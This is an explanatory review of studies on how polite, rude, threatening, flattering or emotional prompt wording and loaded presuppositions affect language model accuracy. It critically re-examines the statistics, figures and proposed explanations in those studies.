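Asking 500 different questions once gives a margin of error less than half as large as asking 50 questions ten times each. The real values of V and W for ChatGPT-4o are unknown, but repeating questions is not more informative than asking different ones, whatever those values are.

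The rerun used the same 50-question test, so the small number of questions doesn't fully explain why the result reversed. Something else must have differed between the two occasions. OpenAI may have updated the model, or replies collected on one day may resemble one another more than replies collected months apart. Ten runs from a single session can't measure either kind of variation, so the p-values were too small even for conclusions about these 50 questions alone.

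### Seven tones on 570 questions

Dobariya and Kumar also ran a larger test, with ten questions from each of the 57 MMLU subjects. They added two extreme tones, flattering (such as "You are the smartest and most knowledgeable one I have known") and threatening (such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). They tested four models, again with ten runs in each tone.

| Tone | ChatGPT-4o | ChatGPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
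|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

Threats lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score by 11 points and ChatGPT-4o's by 2 points. Flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score by 10 points. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.3 points higher with threats than with neutral prompts.

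The two largest drops are too big to be explained by the choice of test questions. Even if 30% of the questions changed outcome, the margin of error for 570 questions asked once would be 4.5 points. If 10% changed, the margin would be 2.6 points, or about 1.9 with ten runs on the assumptions above. The smallest effect, a 1.3-point gain from threatening Gemini 2.5 Flash, could therefore easily disappear with other questions. The 2-point loss for ChatGPT-4o is borderline.

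Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave the same answers in all ten runs, so the repeats added no information. Dobariya and Kumar therefore compared its answers question by question. In this larger test, the model did significantly worse with flattering, threatening and very rude prompts than with neutral ones. In the smaller 50-question test, by contrast, it had scored highest with very rude prompts, at 92% compared with 84% for neutral ones.

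All six other tones, from flattery to threats, lowered ChatGPT-5-nano's score and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's compared with the neutral prompts, which had no added phrase. Part of this pattern may have arisen because extra text of any kind slightly harmed ChatGPT-5-nano's accuracy and slightly helped Gemini 2.5 Flash's. That can't explain why threats were so much worse than the other phrases for ChatGPT-5-nano, though refusals might explain some of the difference.

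Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone switches models between modes of reasoning, but they call this speculative. They also looked for subjects in which Gemini 2.5 Flash was especially sensitive to tone, and found gaps of 18 to 23 points between the best and worst tone in professional law, formal logic and three school subjects. Each subject had only ten questions, which they acknowledge is too few to rely on. The gaps therefore amount to about two questions per subject, the same problem as in the original study.

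### The large drops disappear

In July 2026, the same two researchers published a further test with the same 570 questions and four models. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) mainly tested whether tone makes replies longer and therefore more expensive, but it also recorded accuracy. The researchers made all the added phrases similar in length, at 18 to 25 words, and gave the neutral version its own phrase. They also told the models to reason step by step in writing before choosing a letter.

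The table compares the four most striking results of the earlier test with the new test's results for the same models and tones. Each figure is the difference from neutral in percentage points.

| Model and tone | Earlier test | July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5-nano, threatening | −11.1 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT-4o, threatening | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, flattering | −10.4 | −1.4 |
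| Gemini 2.5 Flash, threatening | +1.3 | −1.6 |

Three of the four effects changed direction, and the fourth became much smaller. The written reasoning is the most likely cause. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's neutral score from 71% to 88%, and a model that works through a problem has more opportunity to recover from a distracting opening. But the threats and the flattery were also reworded. The new threat, "your environment will be wiped and permanently terminated", is less abusive than some of the old ones. The July test changed too many things at once to show which of them affected the results.

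The largest remaining difference was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 3.0 points lower with rude prompts than with neutral ones. Kumar and Dobariya counted 25 questions that it got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. The net loss was 17 questions, so it must have got about 8 right only with the rude prompt. Chance would produce a split as uneven as 25 to 8 only about once in 200 tries. However, this model has 21 pairs of tones to compare, and the widest of 21 gaps will often look this unlikely even when it is due to chance.

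In about 20 of the 25 cases, the model picked a plausible wrong answer, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. The rude phrase may have encouraged shortcuts because it begins "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", which is an instruction to be brief as well as an insult. Three of the four models gave their shortest replies to this prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also had its lowest accuracy with it, 2.5 points below neutral. A polite request for a quick answer might have had the same effect. However, Flash Lite's replies to the rude prompt were 35% longer on average than to the neutral one, so brevity can't be the whole explanation for that model.

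Tone affected the length of replies much more than their accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the average length ranged from about 1,220 tokens (words or parts of words) with neutral prompts to about 2,200 with polite ones, while accuracy varied by 3 points.

### The same phrases on 1,446 questions

Cai and colleagues had already tested two of Dobariya and Kumar's original phrases in December 2025, the very polite "Would you be so kind" and the very rude "You poor creature". They used a bigger set of 1,446 questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, US history, philosophy and law. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout.

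Cai and colleagues' confidence intervals allow for the limited number of questions, unlike the p-values from the 50-question test. Of 54 comparisons within single subjects, only four were statistically significant:

| Subject and model | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophy, GPT-4o mini | Neutral minus very rude | +3.1 (0.8 to 5.4) |
| Philosophy, GPT-4o mini | Very polite minus neutral | −2.1 (−3.8 to −0.5) |
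| Philosophy, Llama 4 Scout | Neutral minus very rude | +3.2 (0.9 to 5.6) |
| Law, Llama 4 Scout | Neutral minus very rude | +1.9 (0.1 to 3.8) |

If tone had no effect, about 5% of the 54 comparisons, or two or three, would still come out significant. Cai and colleagues didn't correct for this, and none of the four significant results would remain so after the simplest correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons.

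Pooling the subjects gave more convincing evidence. Across the three humanities subjects, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.9 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones (interval 0.7 to 3.1). That result would remain significant after correction for all 18 pooled comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect of tone anywhere.

Cai and colleagues conclude that significant effects occur only in the humanities. In their pooled results, however, GPT-4o mini scored 1.4 points higher in the sciences with very polite prompts than with very rude ones. The interval barely excludes zero (0.1 to 2.7), so this difference may well be due to chance, but it weakens their conclusion.

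The anatomy figures also contain mistakes. For GPT-4o mini, the paper gives a difference of 1.23 points between very polite and very rude prompts, but the other two differences in the same row and the midpoint of the interval both imply 1.98. For Llama 4 Scout, it gives 1.73, but the same checks imply 0.25. Neither difference is significant whichever value is used, so the mistakes don't affect the conclusions.

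Most of the differences are small, but their direction is informative. In 36 comparisons with a neutral or very polite version, very rude prompts scored lower in 27, higher in 5 and the same in 4. These aren't 36 independent results, since each very rude score appears in two comparisons. Still, the phrase that seemed to help ChatGPT-4o on 50 questions did not help three other models on 1,446 questions.

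### Orders, tips and threats

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of politeness on accuracy by beginning each question with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions so hard that people with doctorates in the relevant field get about 65% right. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each question 100 times in each condition.

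Over the whole set, the two openings gave about the same accuracy, whereas removing the instruction about how to format the answer lowered it. On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed between the openings by up to 60 percentage points, and was sometimes higher with "please" and sometimes with the command. With 100 replies to each version, chance is unlikely to produce a gap of more than about 25 points on any of the 198 questions, so the larger differences are real. They aren't necessarily effects of politeness, because another change of a few words might have affected accuracy just as much, and the study didn't test a second polite opening.

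Meincke and colleagues at Wharton tested bribes and threats because people commonly recommend them. They quote Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that "models tend to do better if you threaten them." They added eight passages to the GPQA questions and to 100 engineering questions with ten options each. In some passages, the user threatened to punch the model or kick a puppy, and in others the user offered a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Five models answered every question 25 times with each passage.

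No passage helped in every case. Each set of questions had 40 comparisons with the unaltered prompt, and about two would be significant by chance. Meincke and colleagues found five significant differences on GPQA and ten on the engineering questions, so some of the effects are probably real. All but one were in two older Gemini models, and the two GPT-4o models had none. The differences on GPQA were small. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy with "This is very important to my career!" differed from its baseline by 4 points.

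The two most striking results have little to do with the threat or reward itself. One passage was written as an email between two people and warned that the model would be shut down unless it answered correctly every time. Accuracy dropped sharply in the Gemini models because they replied to the email instead of answering the question. Another passage told the model that it needed money for its mother's cancer treatment and would earn a billion dollars for doing the task well. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored nearly 10 points higher on the engineering questions with this passage. This is weak evidence that large rewards work, because the passage also called the model an expert and asked it to complete the task fully, and the gain was the best of 80 results.

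Meincke and colleagues emphasise that accuracy on single questions changed by up to 36 percentage points in either direction. This is less remarkable than the 60 points in their earlier report, because each version of a question had only 25 replies. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 replies has a standard error of 14 points. Among 198 questions, chance alone could produce one or two changes of 36 points.

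A smaller experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, *prompt framing changes llm performance and safety*, also found no notable benefit from reframing GPQA questions or questions about common misconceptions, but flattery and threats raised scores on Python programming tasks. The experiment ran only once and had large standard errors, so the programming result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

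### Insults compared with random words

None of these studies separates the effect of an insult from the effect of any other unnecessary text. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding one word to the end of each of 900 questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. The word was polite ("kindly"), random ("banana"), or insulting, in three strengths from "silly" to strong profanity. The models could reply with only one token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

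| Model | No added word | Polite | Random | Strong profanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 32.3 | 30.4 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

Random words lowered accuracy more than strong profanity did in six of the seven models, and about equally in the seventh, Gemma 2 2B. Even polite words significantly lowered accuracy in four models. Much of the accuracy loss that earlier studies attributed to rudeness could therefore come from adding irrelevant words to the question.

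Rudeness may still have some effect of its own. In four of the seven models, accuracy fell steadily as the insults got stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored 59.6% with mild insults, 56.3% with moderate ones and 46.9% with profanity. Refusals don't explain this, since they made up less than 2.2% of replies. But profanity is a stranger ending for an exam question than "silly", so the stronger insults may have been more disruptive because they were more out of place, as "banana" was.

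The one-token limit makes these numbers a poor guide to ordinary use, because the models had to answer mathematics problems without any working. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models reply freely, the added words had smaller effects, most of which were no longer significant. The large drops that Dobariya and Kumar had found also disappeared once the models wrote out their reasoning. Insults and threats therefore seem to do the most harm when a model has to answer immediately, and to matter less when a chatbot can reply at normal length. The 28,000-trial test of newer models by Joshi and colleagues fits this view, since it found a difference of only about a point between emotional and neutral wording.

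## Alarmist drift and embellishment

A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and frightened people tend to write about danger. A fearful question could therefore lead the model to exaggerate the danger in its answer. For example, if a user asks in a panic whether water at the top of Mount Everest can be made safe to drink, the model might reply that boiling is useless there. In fact, water boils there at about 70 °C, and a few minutes at that temperature kills most of the germs that make people ill.

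Alarmist drift is the proposed tendency of answers to negative prompts to become speculative, exaggerated or fearful. Embellishment is the proposed tendency of answers to positive prompts to include flattering or optimistic details that aren't true. For example, a user who is delighted about having tea on a mountain summit might read that the low boiling point of water there brings out more of the flavour, when cooler water extracts less.

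Gandhi and Gandhi write that the loss of accuracy under negative prompts "likely stems from" speculative, exaggerated or alarmist replies, and they attribute much of the loss under positive prompts to optimism and "subtle embellishments". They didn't test either explanation. That would require sorting the false claims by type and checking whether negative prompts led to more alarming ones, but they report only overall accuracy.

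They do report that the tone of a prompt carried over into some kinds of reply more than others. Stories, essays and blog posts picked up the most emotion and sometimes exaggerated it. Conversational replies kept the user's tone but softened its extremes, while legal, financial and technical replies stayed formal. Health replies intensified negative emotion, perhaps to convey empathy.

Gandhi and Gandhi describe the link between tone and accuracy as consistent across all the areas they tested. This doesn't fit alarmist drift well, because if alarm caused the errors, accuracy should have fallen most in the areas where replies picked up the most emotion, and hardly at all in technical writing. The size of the drop may still have varied between areas.

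### What length can explain

Positive prompts produced essays and blog-style replies that were 8.1% longer than the neutral versions, and replies to negative prompts were 17.6% shorter. A longer answer has more room for invented detail, so length might explain some of the lost accuracy.

The table gives rounded results for a hypothetical example in which the neutral answer contains 40 claims, the number of claims rises and falls with the answer's length, and the published accuracy rates apply to single claims.

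| Tone of prompt | Claims | Accuracy | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40 | 92.3% | 36.9 | 3.1 |
| Positive | 43 | 89.7% | 38.8 | 4.5 |
| Negative | 33 | 84.5% | 27.9 | 5.1 |

The positive answer has about three more claims than the neutral one, and between one and two more false claims. Added detail could account for the whole drop in accuracy only if about 42% of the added claims were false.

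Extra length doesn't normally lower accuracy that much. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and checked each claim. Factual precision was 94.5% at about 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. If claims are spread evenly through the text, about 10% of those in the second hundred words were false. At that rate, the three extra claims in the example would lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, not 2.6.

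The researchers attribute the decline to "facts exhaustion," in which the model first uses the facts it is surest of and then has to add less certain ones. Additions would have to be far less reliable than these to explain the drop in accuracy with positive prompts. Embellishment would produce such additions, but the drop is also small enough to be due to chance.

The negative answer's shorter length can't explain most of its drop in accuracy. It has seven fewer claims than the neutral answer but two more false ones. Even if the shortening had removed only true claims, accuracy would have fallen to 90.7%, which would account for about a fifth of the measured drop. The rest must come from false claims that the neutral answer didn't contain. Those claims could be alarmist, but the count doesn't show what kind of errors they were.

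"Drift" also implies that one exaggeration leads to another. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested something similar by putting a factual error, such as a wrong birth date, into the first sentence of each biography and having GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2% after a false opening and 90.8% after the original one, so the error didn't spread. However, an opening about mortal danger might push later mistakes in a particular direction, which a wrong birth date wouldn't do.

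### Emotional rebound

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, reports what looks like the opposite of alarmist drift. GPT-4 answered 52 questions, each asked in three tones, and rated each of its own answers as positive, neutral or negative. It rated 11.5% of its answers as negative for both negative and neutral prompts, but it rated 34.6% of its answers to negative prompts as positive, compared with 15.4% for neutral prompts. Bardol calls this "emotional rebound" and suggests that training with human feedback taught the model to comfort unhappy users.

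GPT-4 was instructed to rate whether its answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question, not how gloomy the answer was. A comforting reply such as "No, you're in no danger" would be negative, and an alarming one such as "Yes, you could die" would be affirmative. The ratings therefore don't count against alarmist drift, as they would if they measured gloom.

Bardol's negative prompts add another ambiguity because they ask the model to agree with a doubt. In the prompt where the user doubts that coffee improves concentration, an affirmative reply could mean that coffee does help or that the user is right to doubt it.

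The figures also conflict. The results table implies that 6 of the 52 replies to negative prompts were negative, but the text gives 14. The abstract reports that about 14% of replies to these prompts were negative, 58% neutral and 28% positive, but those are the shares for all 156 replies. Bardol also concludes that tone had almost no effect on sensitive topics such as justice and drugs. Yet on those topics, 67% of replies to negative prompts were negative, compared with 8% of replies to neutral prompts and none of the replies to positive ones. The model seems to have matched the prompt's tone there instead of rebounding.

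Better evidence on the tone of replies comes from Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*. They had 334 people talk to a chatbot about subjects ranging from gratitude to depression, and other language models rated the sentiment of each side from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, but its tone also followed the user's:

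chatbot's sentiment ≈ 3.90 + 0.59 × user's sentiment

This line gives a chatbot score of about 5.1 for a gloomy user who scores 2 and 8.6 for a cheerful user who scores 8. A reply can therefore be more positive than the user and still be gloomier than the reply a happier user would get. Systems may also differ. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that chatbots' own emotion scores rose after a sudden burst of emotion from the user, and interpreted the rise as escalation.

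None of these studies checked whether the replies were true. Emotional rebound would at most rule out alarm that shows in the tone, because a calm reply can still contain the false claim that boiling water is useless on Everest. Rebound could even lead to more errors on negative prompts if a model reassures anxious users too readily. For example, it might falsely tell them that the water there is always clean, which is an error without any alarmism.

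### Loaded questions without the emotion

The rewritten prompts may have lowered accuracy for reasons other than emotion. "Why are 2024 policies failing?" presupposes that the policies are failing, and several experiments show that presuppositions can lead models to give false answers even when worded calmly.

The largest of these is *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* by Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), who collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They wrote five prompts for each claim, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming it. One false claim was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. A reply counted as accurate if it agreed with a true claim or disagreed with a false one. The table gives the percentage of accurate replies from two models that reason before answering.

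| What the user does | Gemini 2.5 Pro, true claims | Gemini 2.5 Pro, false claims | GPT-5 Mini, true claims | GPT-5 Mini, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 80.3 | 84.0 | 68.6 | 79.2 |
| Mentions the claim and asks for more | 84.0 | 79.2 | 76.9 | 71.1 |
| Treats the claim as established and asks for evidence | 86.1 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 66.7 |
| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 88.9 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 61.4 |
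| Demands a report confirming it | 91.4 | 58.8 | 75.0 | 63.3 |

When the user treated a false claim as established, Gemini's accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points and GPT-5 Mini's by 12.5. Gandhi and Gandhi found a 7.8-point drop for negative prompts, so presuppositions can cause a drop of about that size with no emotion in the prompt.

But presuppositions also raised accuracy when the claim was true, by 5.8 points for Gemini and 9.6 for GPT-5 Mini. Loaded questions therefore lower average accuracy only if enough of them presuppose something false. With GPT-5 Mini's figures, almost four in five presuppositions would have to be false to produce a 7.8-point drop. With Gemini's, the drop would be slightly smaller than that even if all of them were false. These comparisons are rough because Sathyanathan and colleagues scored whether a reply agreed with one claim, not how many of the reply's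 own claims were true. The older models that Gandhi and Gandhi tested might also have been easier to mislead.

Claims about failing policies are often partly true, which makes them harder to score. For claims with mixed evidence, Sathyanathan and colleagues counted only a balanced reply as accurate. Even when the question was neutral, Gemini gave a balanced reply 4.4% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 16.4% of the time, so a presupposition could not lower their accuracy much further.

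The researchers also read 240 replies in which two smaller models had supported false claims. In 43% of them, the models' reasoning showed them selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12% involved invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article or report. A calm request to defend a false claim can therefore lead to exaggeration and invented detail, so finding them in replies to emotional prompts wouldn't prove that emotion caused them.

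Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the positions of German political parties, and it answered 76.5% of direct questions correctly. When a question presupposed a false position, GPT-4o accepted the falsehood in 41.4% of replies, rejected it in 38.1% and was imprecise in the rest. They asked each of these loaded questions three times. Even on facts that GPT-4o got right in all six direct tests, it rejected the falsehood every time for only 53% of the loaded questions.

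Newer models may do better on obvious cases. *MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models handle simple false-premise questions easily and that researchers now need subtler ones. The presupposition that a policy has failed is subtle in this sense, since no single fact refutes it.

The medical questions in the study by Yun and colleagues also point to presupposition. Among the twelve pairs of single questions, the models' conclusions differed most between "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Both wordings presuppose part of the answer, whereas "Does X work for Y?" leaves it open. The researchers suggest another explanation, that questions about effectiveness require the model to weigh the evidence for itself.

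The effect was also larger in conversations. Changing the framing from positive to negative lowered agreement between replies from 75.4% to 72.4% in single questions, and from 78.4% to 70.7% in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. An annoyed user who keeps insisting that something has failed may therefore influence the answers more than a single loaded question would.

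### Separating tone from presupposition

Zhao and colleagues and others found small effects when they added an emotional sentence and left the question unchanged, as the loaded-question explanation predicts. But most of those tests scored only the final answer against an answer key, so they are weak evidence against alarmist drift, which concerns the additional claims in a long answer.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of political questions. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) changed the questions' wording and premises in separate experiments on ten models. The wording experiment replaced terms such as "undocumented migrants" with "illegal immigrants" without changing the underlying question. The premise experiment added assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy.

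Switching between the two sides' terms moved the models' answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale of political stance, while switching between their premises moved them by 1.14 points. This suggests that a loaded premise influences the kind of answer Gandhi and Gandhi tested more than loaded vocabulary does. For eight of the ten models, premises had a larger effect on written answers than on multiple-choice ones.

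The comparison has limits, some of which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out. A term such as "illegal immigrants" can itself carry an assumption, and the questions with opposing premises differed in other ways too. The study also measured political stance rather than truth, and political vocabulary isn't the same as emotion, since a person can write "illegal immigrants" calmly.

A better test would cross tone with presupposition, as in this example:

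| | Takes nothing for granted | Takes a false claim for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Does boiling make water safe to drink at the top of Mount Everest? | Why doesn't boiling make water safe to drink at the top of Mount Everest? |
| Fearful | I'm terrified for my daughter. Does boiling make water safe to drink at the top of Mount Everest? | I'm terrified for my daughter. Why doesn't boiling make water safe to drink at the top of Mount Everest? |

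Comparing the rows would show the effect of fear, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the presupposition. If fear lowered accuracy only in the right-hand column, its main effect would be to make models less likely to correct a false claim. A full test would also need cheerful prompts and true presuppositions, since both could change the average.

The wording would also have to keep the user's certainty constant. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) added opposing opinions to the same prompts and found that six models generally followed the user's opinion more when it sounded more certain. Commands had the most consistent effect, and questions often had a weaker one. Angry people often sound more certain than worried people, so a difference between the effects of anger and fear could be due to certainty.

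Researchers would then have to sort the false claims by type. The categories in *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health advice, could help. The paper labels replies that encourage worst-case "what if" thinking separately from those that acknowledge a low risk or offer direct reassurance. A study of accuracy would also need categories for flattering detail, acceptance of a false presupposition, and plain mistakes such as a wrong date.

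If alarmist drift causes the errors, fearful prompts should produce more exaggerated dangers, even when the question contains no presupposition. If embellishment causes them, cheerful prompts should produce more flattering inventions, even when researchers ask for answers of the same length. If loaded questions are the cause, most of the additional errors should support the presupposition, whatever the user's mood. If emotional prompts instead produced more wrong dates, heights and names, and these errors made the news neither better nor worse overall, the cause would have to be something that makes the model worse at retrieving or using information from its training.

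## Interference with retrieval and reasoning

Gandhi and Gandhi also suggest that emotional content interferes with a model's "capacity for precise information retrieval and reasoning". They didn't test this explanation either. Unlike alarmist drift, it predicts more mistakes even on questions whose answers can't be alarmist or flattering, such as an arithmetic problem about how many marbles a girl has left.

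### How emotional words reach the answer

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers and updates these lists in layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into the current one. The model gives every available token a score and converts the scores into weights:

weightᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The attention weights add up to 1, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a question has ten tokens. The number needed for the answer scores 3 and the other nine tokens score 0, so the number gets 69% of the weight. Adding ten irrelevant tokens that also score 0 would reduce its share to 51%. If those ten added tokens were emotional and scored 1 instead, its share would fall to 36%.

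These scores are invented. A real model does many such calculations in every layer, and training can teach it to give irrelevant text almost no weight. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily cause a mistake. But the example shows how a complaint about a teacher could affect an unrelated sum.

Emotional text in a prompt could affect accuracy in three ways. It could distract the model simply because it is irrelevant, as neutral text would. It could do more harm than the same amount of neutral text. Or it could make the model answer differently, for example more cautiously or after longer reasoning, which could raise accuracy as well as lower it.

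### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

Freda Shi, Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported the early result in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023). *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (2025) cites it along with research on people solving word problems that contain irrelevant information.

The effect has persisted in newer models. *BanglaMATH* (2025) added details to school problems in Bangla that fitted the story but didn't affect the answer. Each detail contained one number, and adding two details lowered the accuracy of both models tested by about 20%. In *DAGGER* (2026), which also used Bangla problems, the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set of problems. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost 14.2 to 19.9 percentage points,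 and they used about five times as many tokens as standard models. The most harmful details concerned a related person or object, because the models confused which quantity belonged to which person or object.

An emotional sentence such as "I'm so worried about this" is a much weaker distractor than an irrelevant detail such as "Her brother has 12 marbles," because it contains no number that a model can use by mistake.

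*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models with irrelevant text that wasn't written to fit the problem. The added text was a random document, a random chat history, or a misleading passage that resembled the question but didn't help answer it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | Misleading passage |
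|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 71.3 | 72.3 | 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 75.3 | 65.9 | 73.2 |

Even unrelated text lowered these models' scores by 3 to 12 points. The drop of "up to 80%" that Lee and colleagues highlight is less typical. It comes from a model with 8 billion parameters and from a harmonic mean over eleven tests, which gives the lowest scores the most influence. With an ordinary average, that model's relative drop would be about 45%.

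A document is much longer than an expression of worry, but length may matter less than similarity to the question. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell and reasoning grew longer as the added text became more similar to the question. Making the added text longer did not lengthen the reasoning. The effect of similarity could explain why Zhao and colleagues saw the most variation on social questions, where a remark about feelings resembles the question.

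Lee and colleagues also measured attention in one small reasoning model as it worked on simple problems with misleading statistics added. Its attention to the statistics was much higher when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is consistent with distraction, but it doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the errors. A model that is already failing to solve a problem might attend more to all the surrounding text.

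*Sticks and Stones* includes the most relevant test of whether emotional wording lowers accuracy simply by distracting the model. Joshi and colleagues first found that positive and negative wording lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. They then added a control condition with irrelevant, unemotional text, and they report that its results further support distraction as the explanation. The similar losses from praise and threats also fit this explanation, since both add text that has no bearing on the answer.

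Joshi and colleagues call the control exploratory because they designed it after seeing the main result. The whole effect is also so small that emotion is hard to separate from distraction. Their uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 implies a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the loss from emotional wording could be between about 0.2 and 2.5 points. If a control with similar precision showed a loss of 1 point, emotion might add nothing, or it might account for more than half of the total.

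### Emotional text compared with neutral text

Dokme and colleagues provide the best evidence that emotional text does more harm than neutral text. Their emotional rewrites averaged 1.16 to 1.53 times the length of the original problems, and their neutral paraphrases averaged 1.15 to 1.19 times. Because the lengths differed, they also compared rewrites of similar relative length. Among those 10 to 20% longer than the original, emotional versions lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and neutral ones by 0.3. Among those 40 to 50% longer, emotional versions lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while neutral ones raised it by 2.0.

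Some of the emotional rewrites that caused errors were no longer than the original problems. In a separate count of 1,675 cases in which a model solved the original problem but not the emotional version, this was true of 286.

Emotional wording is also unusual in a mathematics problem, so unfamiliar language could have caused the errors. To check this, Dokme and colleagues rewrote the problems in other styles and tested two small models on the new versions. They used perplexity to measure how unexpected each style was. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for a language model to predict.

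| Style | Perplexity | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.6 | – |
| Longer neutral paraphrase | 16.5 | about 0 |
| Emotional | 23.0 | about 3 |
| Disgusting content, no emotional words | 22.1 | about 3.5 |
| Archaic, in the style of Shakespeare | 23.0 | none |
| Bureaucratic | 8.1 | none |

The archaically worded problems were as hard to predict as the emotional ones but did not lower accuracy. Simple distraction or unfamiliarity does not easily explain this difference. However, unpleasant content without emotional words lowered accuracy as much as emotional wording did, so the emotion itself may not be the cause.

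The mistakes offer some support for distraction as an explanation. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and east for 8, always at 18 miles per hour, and the question is how far he ends up from home. Qwen 2.5 3B correctly answered 54 miles for the original and both neutral versions. When the wording included a "disgusting 5 hours" and "another revolting 8 hours", it answered 234, the total distance driven.

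Dokme and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort 1,866 mistakes on emotional problems by cause. It attributed 30.0% to emotional language distracting the model from key numbers, compared with 4.5% of mistakes on the original problems. The figure was 13.8% for the neutral paraphrases, which are a fairer comparison because they had also been reworded. Claude could probably see the emotional language while sorting, which may have made it more likely to choose distraction as the cause.

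The results of the six strongest models on school mathematics suggest that emotion caused less of the damage than the averages imply. These models averaged 96.5% on the original problems and 94.2% on the emotional versions. Turning the emotional versions back into neutral language raised the average only to 95.0%, about a third of the loss. GPT-5.4 recovered none of its 1.2-point loss. The emotional rewriting may have blurred some information that the second rewriting couldn't restore.

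Second, one of the worked examples seems to contain such a change. The original problem has 5 schools, each with 7 rows of 8 children, for a total of 280 children. The frightened version, as the paper quotes it, has 7 rows "divided among 5 different Schools", which most people would read as 7 rows in total, or 56 children. Dokme and colleagues present the resulting mistake as a skipped step in the model's reasoning.

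The effects of particular emotions also differ between studies. Dokme and colleagues found the largest average drops in accuracy with disgust (6.4 points) and fear (5.2), and much smaller ones with surprise (2.4) and joy (1.9). In Zhao and colleagues' rewritten problems, surprise caused by far the largest drop. Differences in how the two teams rewrote the problems probably explain some of this.

Tests that add short phrases to a prompt provide weaker evidence that emotion causes the errors. In Shimgekar and colleagues' experiment, adding a random word usually lowered accuracy more than adding profanity. In Kumar and Dobariya's July 2026 test, which used phrases of matched length, accuracy differed only slightly from neutral, in both directions. The evidence for emotional distraction therefore comes mainly from problems that are emotional throughout.

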